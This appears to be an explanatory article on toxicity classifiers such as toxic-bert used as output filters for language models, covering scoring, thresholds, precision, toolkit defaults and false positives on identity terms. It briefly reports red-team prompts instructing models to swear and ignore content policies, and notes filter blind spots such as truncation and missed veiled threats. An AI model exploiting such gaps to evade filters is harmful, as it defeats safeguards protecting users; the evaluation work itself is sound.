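# Toxicity classifiers such as toxic-bert as output filters: how they work, what they wrongly flag, and how they combine with a faithfulness check

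## What is toxic-bert, and how does it turn a text into scores?

A toxicity classifier is a model that gives a text a score between 0 and 1 for being rude, abusive or hateful. Website operators first used these models to sort reader comments. Developers now also use them as output filters for large language models, the systems that power chatbots. An output filter checks a language model's answer before the user sees it, and can block the answer, replace it or pass it to a person.

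Unitary, a content-moderation company, released toxic-bert in 2020 as part of Detoxify, an open-source library of three toxicity classifiers called original, unbiased and multilingual. toxic-bert is the one called original. Unitary took BERT, a neural network for reading text that Google published in 2018, and trained it further on Wikipedia comments that crowd-workers had rated. Anyone can download toxic-bert and run it on an ordinary computer without sending text to an outside company.

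### What the raters meant by "toxic"

The definition of "toxic" here comes from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse. Jigsaw asked raters to grade each comment as Very Toxic, Toxic, Hard to Say or Not Toxic. Unitary's *toxic bert* model card, the model's documentation, defines a Toxic comment as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that was somewhat likely to make the rater leave a discussion or give up on sharing a view. A Very Toxic comment was very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to have that effect.

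Raters therefore judged a comment by its likely effect on a conversation. Nobody asked them whether it was false, illegal or dangerous, so a polite lie is not toxic in this sense.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute the premise that toxic comments drive people away. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, which suggests that the same post can repel some readers and hold others. They also report that Jigsaw's annotation scheme let raters label a comment toxic for rudeness alone or for being likely to drive people away alone, although the public definition requires both. They warn against equating toxicity with hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or race, while toxicity covers rudeness towards anyone about anything.

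### Three competitions and their comments

Jigsaw launched its own classifier, Perspective API, in 2017 as a free service that other programs could query over the internet. *How AI Is Learning to Identify Toxic Online Content*, a Scientific American article by three members of Unitary's staff, describes the complaints that soon followed: a single toxicity score was of little use to a site that wanted to catch threats but allow profanity, and neutral sentences that named a social group received high scores. Jigsaw's research project, Conversation AI, responded by inviting outside developers to improve on it in three competitions on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where programmers compete to build the best model for a given dataset.

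toxic-bert was trained on comments from the 2018 Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, a competition to build a model that could tell kinds of toxicity apart. The comments came from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue over articles. The copy in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue has 159,571 comments for training and 63,978 for testing. According to Jigsaw, 5,000 crowd-workers rated the comments. Each comment has six labels, and each label is 1 if a majority of the comment's raters chose it and 0 if not.

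In 2019 Jigsaw took up the complaint about social groups with a much larger set of comments. They came from Civil Comments, a commenting plugin. According to Hugging Face, the company that hosts toxic-bert, the plugin ran on about 50 independent news sites between 2015 and 2017. TensorFlow's copy of the data has 1,804,874 comments in the training portion alone. Jigsaw added labels for the identities that comments mention so that competitors could measure errors for each group. The 2020 competition combined the English data from both earlier years and tested models on comments in Turkish, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and French.

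The two datasets record disagreement differently. In Civil Comments, a toxicity label is the fraction of raters who chose it, according to the code for Hugging Face's *civil comments*. If seven raters in ten call a comment toxic, a model trained on such labels might predict a 70% likelihood that someone will find it toxic, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The Wikipedia data uses majority labels, so a comment that six raters in ten found toxic gets the same label, 1, as a comment that all ten found toxic. A score of 0.7 from toxic-bert is therefore not an estimate that 70% of people would object.

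Unitary's staff found that no competitor had publicly released a trained model. They borrowed ideas from the best entries, trained one model for each of the three competitions, and published the models as Detoxify.

### From text to six scores

toxic-bert first cuts the text into tokens. These are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,522 entries. Common words get a token of their own, and rarer ones break into several. The model uses the "uncased" version of BERT, which ignores capital letters, so an insult in capitals looks the same as one in lower case. The configuration file on Hugging Face sets a limit of 512 tokens, a few hundred English words. A longer text has to lose its end or go through in parts.

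Each token then becomes a list of 768 numbers, and these lists pass through twelve layers. In every layer, the model updates each token's numbers using those of the tokens before and after it, so the numbers for "kill" differ between "kill the process" and "kill you". BERT places a special marker in front of the text, and after the last layer the numbers at that marker serve as a summary of the whole text, written *h*.

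For each label *k*, the model computes a weighted sum of the numbers in *h* and adds a constant:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

The result can be any number, positive or negative. A function called the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

score_k = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_k))

A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05. The six labels are toxic, severe_toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity_hate, which means an attack on a social group.

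Because every label has its own sigmoid, a high score for one label takes nothing away from the others, and the six need not sum to 1. Laura Hanu, who built Detoxify at Unitary, gave an example on the code-hosting site GitHub, in reply to pentegroom (2021), in *Mismatched results between your lib vs huggingface*. For "shut up, you idiot!" the model returned these scores:

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
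| toxic | 0.995 |
| insult | 0.959 |
| obscene | 0.871 |
| severe_toxic | 0.080 |
| identity_hate | 0.015 |
| threat | 0.002 |

The six scores add up to 2.92. They are independent only in the sense that they don't have to sum to 1. All six come from the same summary *h*, and in the training data the five labels other than toxic are meant to be subcategories of it, so an insult normally raises at least two scores together.

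Severity has its own label, which scores only 0.080 here, so the 0.995 does not mean "extremely offensive". Hartmann and colleagues point out more generally that scores from such classifiers do not correspond to severity, agreement among raters or how common toxicity is, unless someone calibrates them against one of those things.

### Thresholds and errors

To filter texts by their scores, the developer has to choose a threshold, the score at or above which the filter treats a text as toxic. With any threshold, the filter flags some harmless texts, known as false positives, and lets some toxic texts through. The following invented example uses a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 texts, of which 20 are toxic.

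| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of toxic texts that the filter flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, here 18 of 67, or 27%. Most of the flagged texts are therefore harmless, even though the filter flags few of the harmless texts overall. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

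Precision also depends on how common toxic text is. If only 2 of the 1,000 texts were toxic and the filter kept the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag about 50 harmless texts and at most 2 toxic ones, so precision would fall below 4%.

Developers of classifiers mostly report a different number, AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC requires no threshold, so it is useful for comparing models on the same data, but a developer can't use it to work out how many good answers a filter will block. It would be the same in both examples above.

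### The three Detoxify models compared

The model card gives one score for each Detoxify model.

| Detoxify name | Base model | Training comments | Score on the card | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original (toxic-bert) | BERT | Wikipedia | 0.98636 | AUC, averaged over the six labels |
| unbiased | RoBERTa | Civil Comments | 0.93639 | Overall AUC combined with AUCs for comments that name social groups |
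| multilingual | XLM-RoBERTa | Wikipedia and Civil Comments | 0.91655 | AUC for the main toxicity label only |

RoBERTa is Facebook's more thoroughly trained version of BERT, and XLM-RoBERTa is its multilingual version, trained on text in 100 languages. The unbiased model also has more outputs than toxic-bert. Its Hugging Face configuration lists sixteen: seven for toxicity, including one for sexually explicit text, and nine for identities a comment may mention.

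The scores can't be used to rank the models, even though toxic-bert's is the highest, because each model was tested on different comments with a different measure. The unbiased model's score includes a test of how well it handles comments about social groups, which toxic-bert's score leaves out, so the unbiased model may well be better for such text despite its lower score. Another problem is that the multilingual model's score comes from the competition's validation set, the comments meant for checking a model during development. Unitary notes on the card that it used this set because the test labels were not yet public.

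Unitary's *detoxify 0.5.2* (2024), the page for the current version of the library, lists a test-set score of 89.71 out of 100 for the earlier multilingual model. Unitary retrained that model in October 2021 and raised its score to 92.11, with scores by language ranging from 89.18 for Italian to 97.19 for Turkish. In September 2021, it had retrained the unbiased model on both English datasets, raising its score slightly from 93.64 to 93.74. toxic-bert's score is unchanged at 98.64.

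Toxic-bert, a single model, scores very close to the best Kaggle entry of 2018, which averaged the output of several models and scored 98.86. That is good evidence that Unitary trained it well for Wikipedia comments, but weaker evidence about how it handles other text. Unitary warned in *How well can we detoxify comments online?* that the models were likely to behave in unexpected ways on text unlike their training comments.

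### What the model card recommends, and its warning

Unitary states on the model card that the model is intended for research, fine-tuning (further training on the user's own data, which should reflect real-world demographics), and helping content moderators flag harmful material more quickly. A moderator can still decide that a flagged comment is acceptable. The listed uses do not include automatically blocking a chatbot's answers without human review.

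The card opens with a warning that the versions on Hugging Face "currently give different results to the detoxify library". Hanu explained to pentegroom that the difference came from one step in transformers, the library most people use to run models from Hugging Face. Whenever a model had several labels, transformers applied a function called softmax instead of the sigmoid. Softmax makes the scores add up to 1, so a higher score for one label lowers the others. That suits a model that must pick one answer out of six, but toxic-bert's labels overlap.

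Softmax also lowered the scores of toxic text. "I will kill you" scores 0.907 for toxic and 0.897 for threat under the sigmoid. Softmax, which makes the scores for all labels add up to 1, gave 0.514 and 0.458, so a filter with a threshold of 0.6 would have let the threat pass. For "shut up, you idiot!", softmax would cut the insult score from 0.96 to 0.10.

On veiled threats, pentegroom had noticed that the Hugging Face version did better. "This will not end well for you or your family" scored 0.906 there and only 0.029 in Detoxify. Hanu granted that the models do poorly on subtle cases, but advised against using the softmax scores, which looked arbitrary on neutral text. Hanu was right, because six scores that must total 1 cannot all be low, so a harmless sentence may also get a high score for whichever label ranks highest.

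This fault now appears to be fixed for toxic-bert. In 2021, after version 4.9.2, the transformers developers accepted a change that lets a model's configuration determine which function produces its scores. A forum post, *Problem type if statement seems to be wrong in text_classification.py?*, quotes the relevant lines, which apply the sigmoid to a model marked "multi_label_classification". toxic-bert's configuration has that mark, so an ordinary call in a recent version should return the same kind of score as Detoxify. The warning is still on the model cards, including the one for Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta*, the Hugging Face version of the unbiased model.

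Some differences remain. That card still lists the score from before the 2021 retraining, so a developer should not assume that Hugging Face and the library hold the same unbiased model. The label names also differ: toxic and identity_hate in toxic-bert's configuration are toxicity and identity_attack in the library. The transformers software returns only the highest-scoring label unless the developer asks for all of them, and it falls back to softmax for a fine-tuned copy whose configuration lacks the mark. A developer can check for this by adding up the six scores for a few different texts. If they come to 1 every time, the software is using softmax.

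### Where these tools stand in December 2026

Perspective API, the best-known service of this kind, closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw is closing it because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool has fallen. Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. At its peak the service handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the *New York Times*.

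Researchers had also come to rely on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter language models' training text. The other 18 were critiques of the tool.

According to the survey, this dependence caused serious problems. Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers, so the same text could score differently from one year to the next. When one team rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce abuse, the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of the 37 language models on a well-known toxicity benchmark. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation.

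Many researchers used Perspective for tasks it wasn't designed for. On tweets by members of the US Congress, its best agreement with human judgments of incivility was an F1 of 0.33 (F1 combines precision and recall, and its maximum is 1). Some researchers also used Perspective both to label training data and to evaluate the resulting models, so a model could score well by repeating Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts to give later work a fixed set of scores for comparison.

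They name Detoxify as the most used open alternative. It avoids the worst of the dependence, since a downloaded model stays the same until its user replaces it and no company can switch it off. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded a change to Detoxify's code as recently as January 2026. Unitary also offers the models as a hosted service through its *Detoxify endpoints*. But the newest models listed on the library's page date from 2021, and slurs and coded insults change faster than that. Detoxify also takes its notion of toxicity and its training comments from Jigsaw, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

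The other main option is a guard model, a language model that judges text against a written safety policy. Developers can run some guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, on their own machines. A guard model lets the developer define what counts as harmful, whereas toxic-bert's definition is fixed by its training data. Hartmann and colleagues point out that whoever writes the policy therefore chooses the definition, and that developers track versions of these instructions no more carefully than they tracked versions of models.

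## How does the classifier screen a language model's output?

Once the language model has written an answer, the filter splits it into units, scores each unit, compares the scores with a threshold and returns a verdict. The classifier receives only the answer unless the developer also includes the user's question or any document that the answer should draw on.

### One answer, step by step

Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* is a ready-made output filter built on toxic-bert. Its documentation gives an example in which a language model answers, "Please look carefully. You are a stupid idiot who can't do anything right."

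The filter splits this answer into two sentences, and toxic-bert scores each one separately. A sentence fails if any of its label scores is above 0.5. The first sentence passes and the second fails, so the whole answer fails, and the error message quotes only the second sentence.

In general terms, let s_jk be the score of sentence *j* for label *k*, and let *t* be the threshold. The filter finds the highest score anywhere in the answer and flags the answer if that score reaches the threshold:

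flag if max over j and k of s_jk ≥ t

The developer decides separately what happens to a flagged answer. Guardrails AI can delete the toxic sentences, raise an error or ask the language model to try again, among other options. Its default setting, "noop" (short for "no operation"), reports the verdict but doesn't block the answer. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a similar arrangement, in which the company's service scores every generated text by default and returns a flag to the application, and the application's developer decides what to do with it.

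### Whole answers or single sentences

The simplest method is to score the whole answer at once. toxic-bert then compresses the whole answer into one summary, and an insult in the middle of 300 words of useful advice may affect that summary less than it would on its own. A long answer with one glaring insult can still score high because the model doesn't average over sentences, but the developer can't rely on that happening.

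A second problem is that toxic-bert reads at most 512 tokens. LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit from the security company Protect AI, cuts long prompts to the model's maximum length, according to the company's *Changelog*. A filter that cut long answers the same way would not score an insult that comes after the cutoff.

Scoring each sentence separately avoids both problems. Protect AI added this option to its toxicity scanner for better accuracy, and warned that it would be slower. Guardrails AI made it the default.

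But a sentence can look worse alone than in its paragraph. For example, a model might tell someone who has been bullied at work, "Your manager wrote, 'You are useless.' That was unfair, and you can report it." If the classifier scores each sentence separately, the first contains the insult but not the words that condemn it. Abuse quoted in court opinions, which a later section covers, raises the same problem.

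Scoring a model's answer without the prompt can also remove context. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, had language models continue the opening of a sentence and scored only the continuation. One opening described passengers joining an argument. The continuation reported what they shouted, and Detoxify gave it a score of 0.9978. Zhou did not score the opening and continuation together, so it is unclear how much omitting the opening affected the score.

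Sentence scoring also gives the filter more chances to be wrong. Suppose that it wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, and that these errors are independent of one another. The probability that it flags a harmless answer of 20 sentences is then

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18

or 18%. Errors within one answer are probably not independent, since the sentences share a subject and a style, so the real figure is likely to be lower. Even so, a false positive rate measured on sentences says little about the rate for whole answers. To keep the rate for 20-sentence answers at 3% under the same assumption, the filter could wrongly flag only about 0.15% of harmless sentences. A developer who switches from whole answers to sentences should therefore choose the threshold again.

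### Checking an answer while it grows

Chatbots usually display an answer as the language model writes it. A filter that waits for the complete answer either makes the user wait or lets the user read unchecked text. One compromise is to hold back each sentence until it passes the filter. A stricter method checks every prefix, meaning the text from the start of the answer up to the latest token.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses prefix checking to test language models before release, not to filter their output live. It explores a model's possible responses to a prompt, starting with the most likely, and calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that the model will break a chosen rule. In the toxicity test, a response breaks the rule if Detoxify scores it, or any prefix of it, at least 0.5 for toxicity or severe toxicity. BEAVER checks after every token, up to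 32 tokens.

A toxicity score can fall as a text grows, so a text that starts out toxic might be harmless as a whole. If only the whole text counted, BEAVER would have to keep exploring to find out. It therefore counts a single toxic prefix as a violation, which lets it discard every continuation at once.

The rule also makes sense for a live filter, since a user who watches the text appear has already read the prefix. But it is stricter than checking only the finished answer. The complete text is the last prefix, so the highest prefix score can't be lower than the score of the complete text. For example, the filter might reject "I'm going to kill" before the model adds "the stuck process".

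Prefix checking also takes a lot of computation. In the toxicity test, BEAVER spent 73% of its time running Detoxify. (In a test for insecure code, where its check took less computation, it spent 90% of its time running the language model.) A live filter follows one answer instead of thousands of possible ones, so it needs far less computation in total, but it still rereads the early words with each check. For an answer of *n* tokens, it calls the classifier *n* times and reads n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. For 300 tokens, that means reading 45,150 tokens, compared with 300 for a single check at the end.

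According to Protect AI's *Toxicity Scanner*, the documentation for LLM Guard's toxicity filter, checking a short text takes about 100 milliseconds on an ordinary Amazon server, 49 after conversion to ONNX, a format for running models faster, and 5 with ONNX on a graphics processor. Running 300 checks would add roughly 15 seconds to an answer at 49 milliseconds each, or 1.5 seconds at 5 milliseconds each. Checking only at the end of each sentence would avoid most of that delay.

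### One threshold or one for each label

Guardrails AI applies the same threshold to every label, so only the highest score determines whether a text is flagged. With toxic-bert, this is usually the general "toxic" score, because the other five labels are meant to be subcategories of it. Filtering on "toxic" alone would probably give the same result for most texts.

The alternative is to give each label *k* its own threshold t_k and flag a text if s_k ≥ t_k for at least one label. A developer can then act on weak signs of a threat while tolerating a good deal of swearing. But a text that scores high for "obscene" normally scores high for "toxic" too, so raising the threshold for "obscene" alone changes almost nothing. The developer would also have to raise the threshold for "toxic" or ignore that label.

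Separate thresholds can also compensate for labels whose scores run higher or lower than others. Akresi's *toxic comment moderator* describes a small classifier with six labels like toxic-bert's, each with its own threshold tuned on validation data after training. Qarvexium's *NoInsult* lists thresholds of about 0.91 for toxicity, 0.95 for threats and 0.98 for obscenity, but only 0.5 for severe toxicity. These numbers suit that model and shouldn't be copied to toxic-bert, but they show how much the best thresholds can differ between labels in one model.

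Some filters add up the label scores instead. Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* supports Celadon, a classifier that rates the severity of five categories, such as religion and violence, from 0 to 3. By default, the scorer flags a text if any category reaches 2 or the total reaches 5. It therefore flags a text that scores 1 in all five categories, which a rule based on the highest score would let through. Adding up toxic-bert's scores would make less sense, because its labels overlap and one insult would count several times.

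### Why 0.99 does not mean "very severe"

Toxic-bert learned from majority labels of 0 or 1, so training pushed its score towards 1 for both mildly rude and vicious comments. A score of 0.99 therefore indicates high confidence that the label applies, and a plain "you idiot" can score as high as a long hateful rant.

The sigmoid then compresses differences between large sums. A sum of 5 gives a score of 0.993, and doubling it to 10 raises the score by less than 0.007.

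In Zhou's experiment, four language models each continued 30,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and toxic-bert scored the continuations. Three continuations by one of the models, Mistral-Nemo, received nearly identical scores. The table shows how much difference such scores can hide by listing them with their log-odds, log(s / (1 − s)), which undo the sigmoid and recover the original sum.

| Continuation | Toxicity score | Log-odds |
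|---|---|---|
| A violent threat by a fictional character | 0.9956 | 5.42 |
| A fan's rant about a losing football club | 0.9951 | 5.31 |
| A report of passengers shouting insults | 0.9978 | 6.12 |

The three texts have little in common except that they all repeat the same swear word. Any threshold up to 0.995 flags all of them. A threshold of 0.997 flags only the reported argument, arguably the least worrying of the three, and misses the violent threat. Raising the threshold therefore doesn't limit the flags to the worst texts.

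Zhou encountered the problem when comparing how extreme the models' worst outputs were. The scores clustered just below 1 and distorted the statistical estimates, so Zhou converted them to log-odds. Developers can do the same when choosing a threshold. Thresholds of 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to log-odds of 0, 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9, so someone who tries only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9 never gets near the scores of these three texts. Storing scores with at least four decimals also helps, because with two they all become 1.00. Converting to log-odds can't add information that the model never learned, so the reported argument still ranks above the threat.

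If most toxic responses score well above 0.8, changing the threshold between 0.4 and 0.8 should have little effect, and results from BEAVER are consistent with this. In an earlier set of runs, Wadhwa and colleagues varied the Detoxify threshold over that range and counted how many of 318 prompts had more than a 10% chance of getting a toxic response from a model. As the threshold rose, the count fell from 251 to 227 for Gemma-3-12B and from 245 to 230 for Qwen2.5-14B. The largest drop was from 243 to 201, for Llama-3.1-8B. This evidence is indirect, because a prompt can still be counted even when some of its responses no longer qualify as toxic.

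A developer who needs to know how severe the toxicity is has to get that elsewhere, such as from toxic-bert's severe_toxic label. Some newer models report a severity level directly. The guard model *Qwen3Guard*, for example, sorts text into Safe, Controversial and Unsafe.

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let L_f be the loss from flagging a harmless text and L_m the loss from missing a toxic one. If scores were true probabilities, flagging would be worthwhile whenever the score was at least L_f / (L_f + L_m). The threshold would be 0.1 if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.5 only if the two were equally bad. But nobody has calibrated toxic-bert's scores for every kind of text a chatbot might produce, so it is safer to have people label a sample of the chatbot's own answers and count both kinds of error at several thresholds.

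### How many flagged answers are really toxic

In an illustrative case, a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, of which 50 are toxic, and the filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 3%. The filter catches 40 toxic answers and misses 10. It also flags about 299 of the 9,950 harmless answers. Precision is 40 out of 339, or about 12%, so roughly seven of every eight flagged answers are harmless.

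The next table keeps the same filter and changes only the number of toxic answers.

| Toxic answers in 10,000 | Toxic answers caught | Harmless answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 300 | 1% |
| 50 | 40 | 299 | 12% |
| 500 | 400 | 285 | 58% |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 150 | 96% |

The general formula, with *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate (the share of all answers that are toxic), is

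precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

This filter's precision reaches 50% when the base rate is f / (r + f), or about 3.6%. At the original base rate of 0.5%, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 3% to about 0.4%, without losing any recall, to reach 50% precision.

Toxic output from ordinary models seems to be rare. In a pilot by Zhou, 2,000 continuations by a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, had a mean toxicity score of 0.0027, even though the openings came from a dataset meant to test for abuse. Since scores can't be negative, at most 0.54% of the texts (0.0027 / 0.5), or about 11, could have scored 0.5 or more. Toxic-bert's false positive rate on these texts was therefore far below the 3% in the example. However, continuations of web sentences are a narrow test, and later sections describe kinds of harmless text on which the rate is much higher.

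Hostile users can produce a very different base rate. Wadhwa and colleagues combined toxic sentence openings with instructions to swear and ignore content policies. Averaged over 300 such prompts, the probability of breaking the toxicity rule was at least 76% for Llama-3.3-70B and between 9% and 32% for Qwen3-4B. Detoxify was the judge, and one toxic prefix was enough to count as a violation, so these are not rates of abuse as people would judge it. The gap between the two studies still matters, because a developer who measures precision on attack prompts, or on a test set in which half the texts are toxic, will get a figure near the bottom of the table, while ordinary traffic may belong near the top.

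### What the toolkits do by default

Two documented toolkits illustrate the usual settings.

| | LLM Guard | Guardrails AI's *Toxic Language* |
|---|---|---|
| Default model | unbiased-toxic-roberta | toxic-bert |
| Default threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unit of text | Sentence or whole text | Sentence by default, whole text as an option |
| Verdict | Toxic or non-toxic | Fails if any label is above the threshold |

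LLM Guard is no longer a good choice for a new project. According to *LLM Guard* (Cankurt), Protect AI has archived the toolkit and no longer maintains its code or models, and the last release dates from May 2025. *LLM Guard Is Archived* (Ben, 2026), a post on a competing vendor's blog, dates the archiving to 9 July 2026. The package still installs, so existing filters keep working. The last release changed how the toolkit calculates its risk score, so a score of 0.7 in logs from before the change may not be equivalent to a 0.7 in later logs.

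Guardrails AI names toxic-bert as its model but lists seven labels, including sexual_explicit, which belongs to the unbiased model. A developer should therefore test whether the filter catches sexually explicit text before relying on it. The list also uses the Detoxify library's label names, some of which differ from those on Hugging Face. A program that uses the wrong names could ignore those scores without raising an error.

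Guardrails AI also offers a version that uses a language model, by default Anthropic's Claude Haiku, instead of toxic-bert. It still checks text sentence by sentence with a threshold of 0.5, but a score of 0.5 may not indicate the same level of toxicity because a different model produces it.

Neither toolkit's documentation gives a false positive rate at 0.5. Guardrails AI says only that this threshold worked best in its own experiments, and advises developers to try others. Both default models were also trained on English comments. In *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, François, Péran and colleagues (2025) found that most open content filters are similarly limited to English text from chatbots.

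A threshold that works on one site can fail on another. Discourse, which makes forum software, used Detoxify to flag users' posts that scored above a threshold each forum could set. This worked well for forums with no tolerance for toxicity, such as those run by brands, but it flagged too many posts on more lenient community forums. Discourse decided to phase the feature out.

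## Why are harmless texts flagged when they name a social group?

In August 2017, Perspective API gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 20% and "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87%. Engadget's *Google's comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reports that Jessamyn West, a Vermont librarian, typed in self-descriptions to see what raised the score after *Wired* used Perspective to rank Vermont as the state with the most toxic commenters. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 13* lists scores of 77% for "I am a woman who is deaf", 74% for "I am a person who is deaf" and 70% for "I am a man who is deaf".

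Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list more scores from the same month.

| Words added to the sentence | "I am a … man" | "I am a … woman" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| white | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| black | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| gay black | 0.82 | 0.87 |

Naming a majority group can also raise the score. Adding "white" to "I am a man" raised it by 0.46, more than adding "gay" did. A word's effect also depends on the rest of the sentence, as "gay" added 0.37 to "I am a man" but only 0.02 to "I am a black woman". This is partly because scores can't exceed 1, but a large difference remains in log-odds (1.7 against 0.2).

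Jigsaw told Engadget that it expected false positives while the tool improved. Roberts (2017), in *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*, reports a fuller explanation from an unnamed person familiar with the company, who said that comments containing such phrases were also likely to contain swearing or other offensive language.

These scores come from Perspective, not toxic-bert, but *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of abusive chatbots, reports that the two models reached the same decision on 96.1% of texts. That figure is an average over everything the study compared, so the models may agree less often on sentences that name a group.

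### How a word becomes evidence of abuse

Jigsaw's own researchers confirmed the explanation by counting words. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, used comments from Wikipedia talk pages, which is also where toxic-bert's training data comes from. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. Bayes' rule then gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

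P(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A program that labeled every comment containing "gay" as toxic would therefore be right more than half the time. The same calculation gives these approximate figures for other words.

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Implied share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
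| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

During training, each toxic comment that contains "gay" pushes the model towards higher scores for texts with that word. Only harmless comments with the word push scores down, and the model sees few of them. A model that reads context, as toxic-bert does, could learn to separate "gay people are disgusting" from "gay people can marry here", but it needs plenty of examples of both. Dixon and colleagues explain that without them, no error signal forces the model to learn the difference.

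How often a word appears in toxic comments explains the scores for "gay" much better than those for "black" and "white", which were hardly more common in toxic comments than elsewhere. Comment length may explain part of the difference. Toxic comments tend to be short, and the imbalance for some identity terms was greatest among short comments. A short sentence like "I am a black man" also has few other words that could lower its score. Scoring a chatbot's answer one sentence at a time therefore carries a further risk, because each sentence is scored as a short text.

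Harmless texts can be flagged this way even if the raters made no mistakes. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a machine learning course, Jigsaw had checked the raters' labels for accuracy before users reported the problem. A second audit then found that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender had toxic labels. In the table of Wikipedia counts, only "gay" passes 50%, so Google may be describing a different set of comments. Jiang and Vosoughi, who summarise the same training material, add that the labels were mostly correct in context.

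Biased labels can still make the problem worse. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists raters' prejudices as a possible cause of bias, along with who posts online and which comments a company picks for rating.

Odds learned from quarrels between Wikipedia editors don't carry over to a chatbot's output. A chatbot that explains marriage law or summarises the news may use the word "gay" hundreds of times without insulting anyone. In Jigsaw slides hosted by Data Council, a naively trained model scored "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" at 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" at 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" at 0.46. A filter with the usual threshold of 0.5 would block the first two and narrowly pass the third.

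### What Jigsaw achieved by adding harmless examples

If missing examples cause the false positives, adding them should help. To test this, Dixon and colleagues first needed sentences that differed only in the group they named. They wrote templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all ___" (toxic), and filled the gaps with about 50 identity terms to produce 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

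They then trained three versions of a convolutional neural network, an older and simpler model than BERT. The baseline learned from 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The second version also learned from 4,620 harmless passages containing the terms with the worst imbalance. The team added enough of these that texts containing each term were toxic about as often as texts in the whole dataset, balancing short and long texts separately. The third version was a control that added 4,620 random passages instead, to test whether any extra text would help.

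The extra passages came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless, so people didn't have to rate every passage. In a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic.

To measure the bias, they compared the false positive rate for each term *t* with the rate for all template sentences together, and added up the differences:

false positive equality difference = Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|

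A result of 0 would mean that harmless sentences had the same chance of a false alarm whichever group they named.

| Training data | False positive equality difference | AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.13 | 0.960 |
| With random passages | 77.72 | 0.957 |
| With chosen passages | 52.94 | 0.959 |

Adding the chosen passages reduced the difference by 29% and barely changed overall accuracy, although they enlarged the training data by less than 4%. Adding random passages didn't help at all, which is strong evidence that the missing examples were a cause. The totals probably cover all ten training runs of each version, because a sum over 50 terms can't exceed 50 for one model. In that case, the typical gap for a term fell from roughly 15 percentage points to roughly 11, which is still large.

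Google publicly reached the same conclusion. In *Fairness matters*, Hutchinson (2018) attributed false alarms on words such as "lesbian" and "transgender" to a lack of variety in the training data, and presented Project Respect as the company's response.

### Three measures, and the one that exposes false positives

An equality difference can change drastically with the chosen threshold. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures based on AUC, which needs no threshold. They split the test texts into those that mention a given group (the subgroup) and all the others (the background). In the measures' names, "positive" means toxic and "negative" means harmless.

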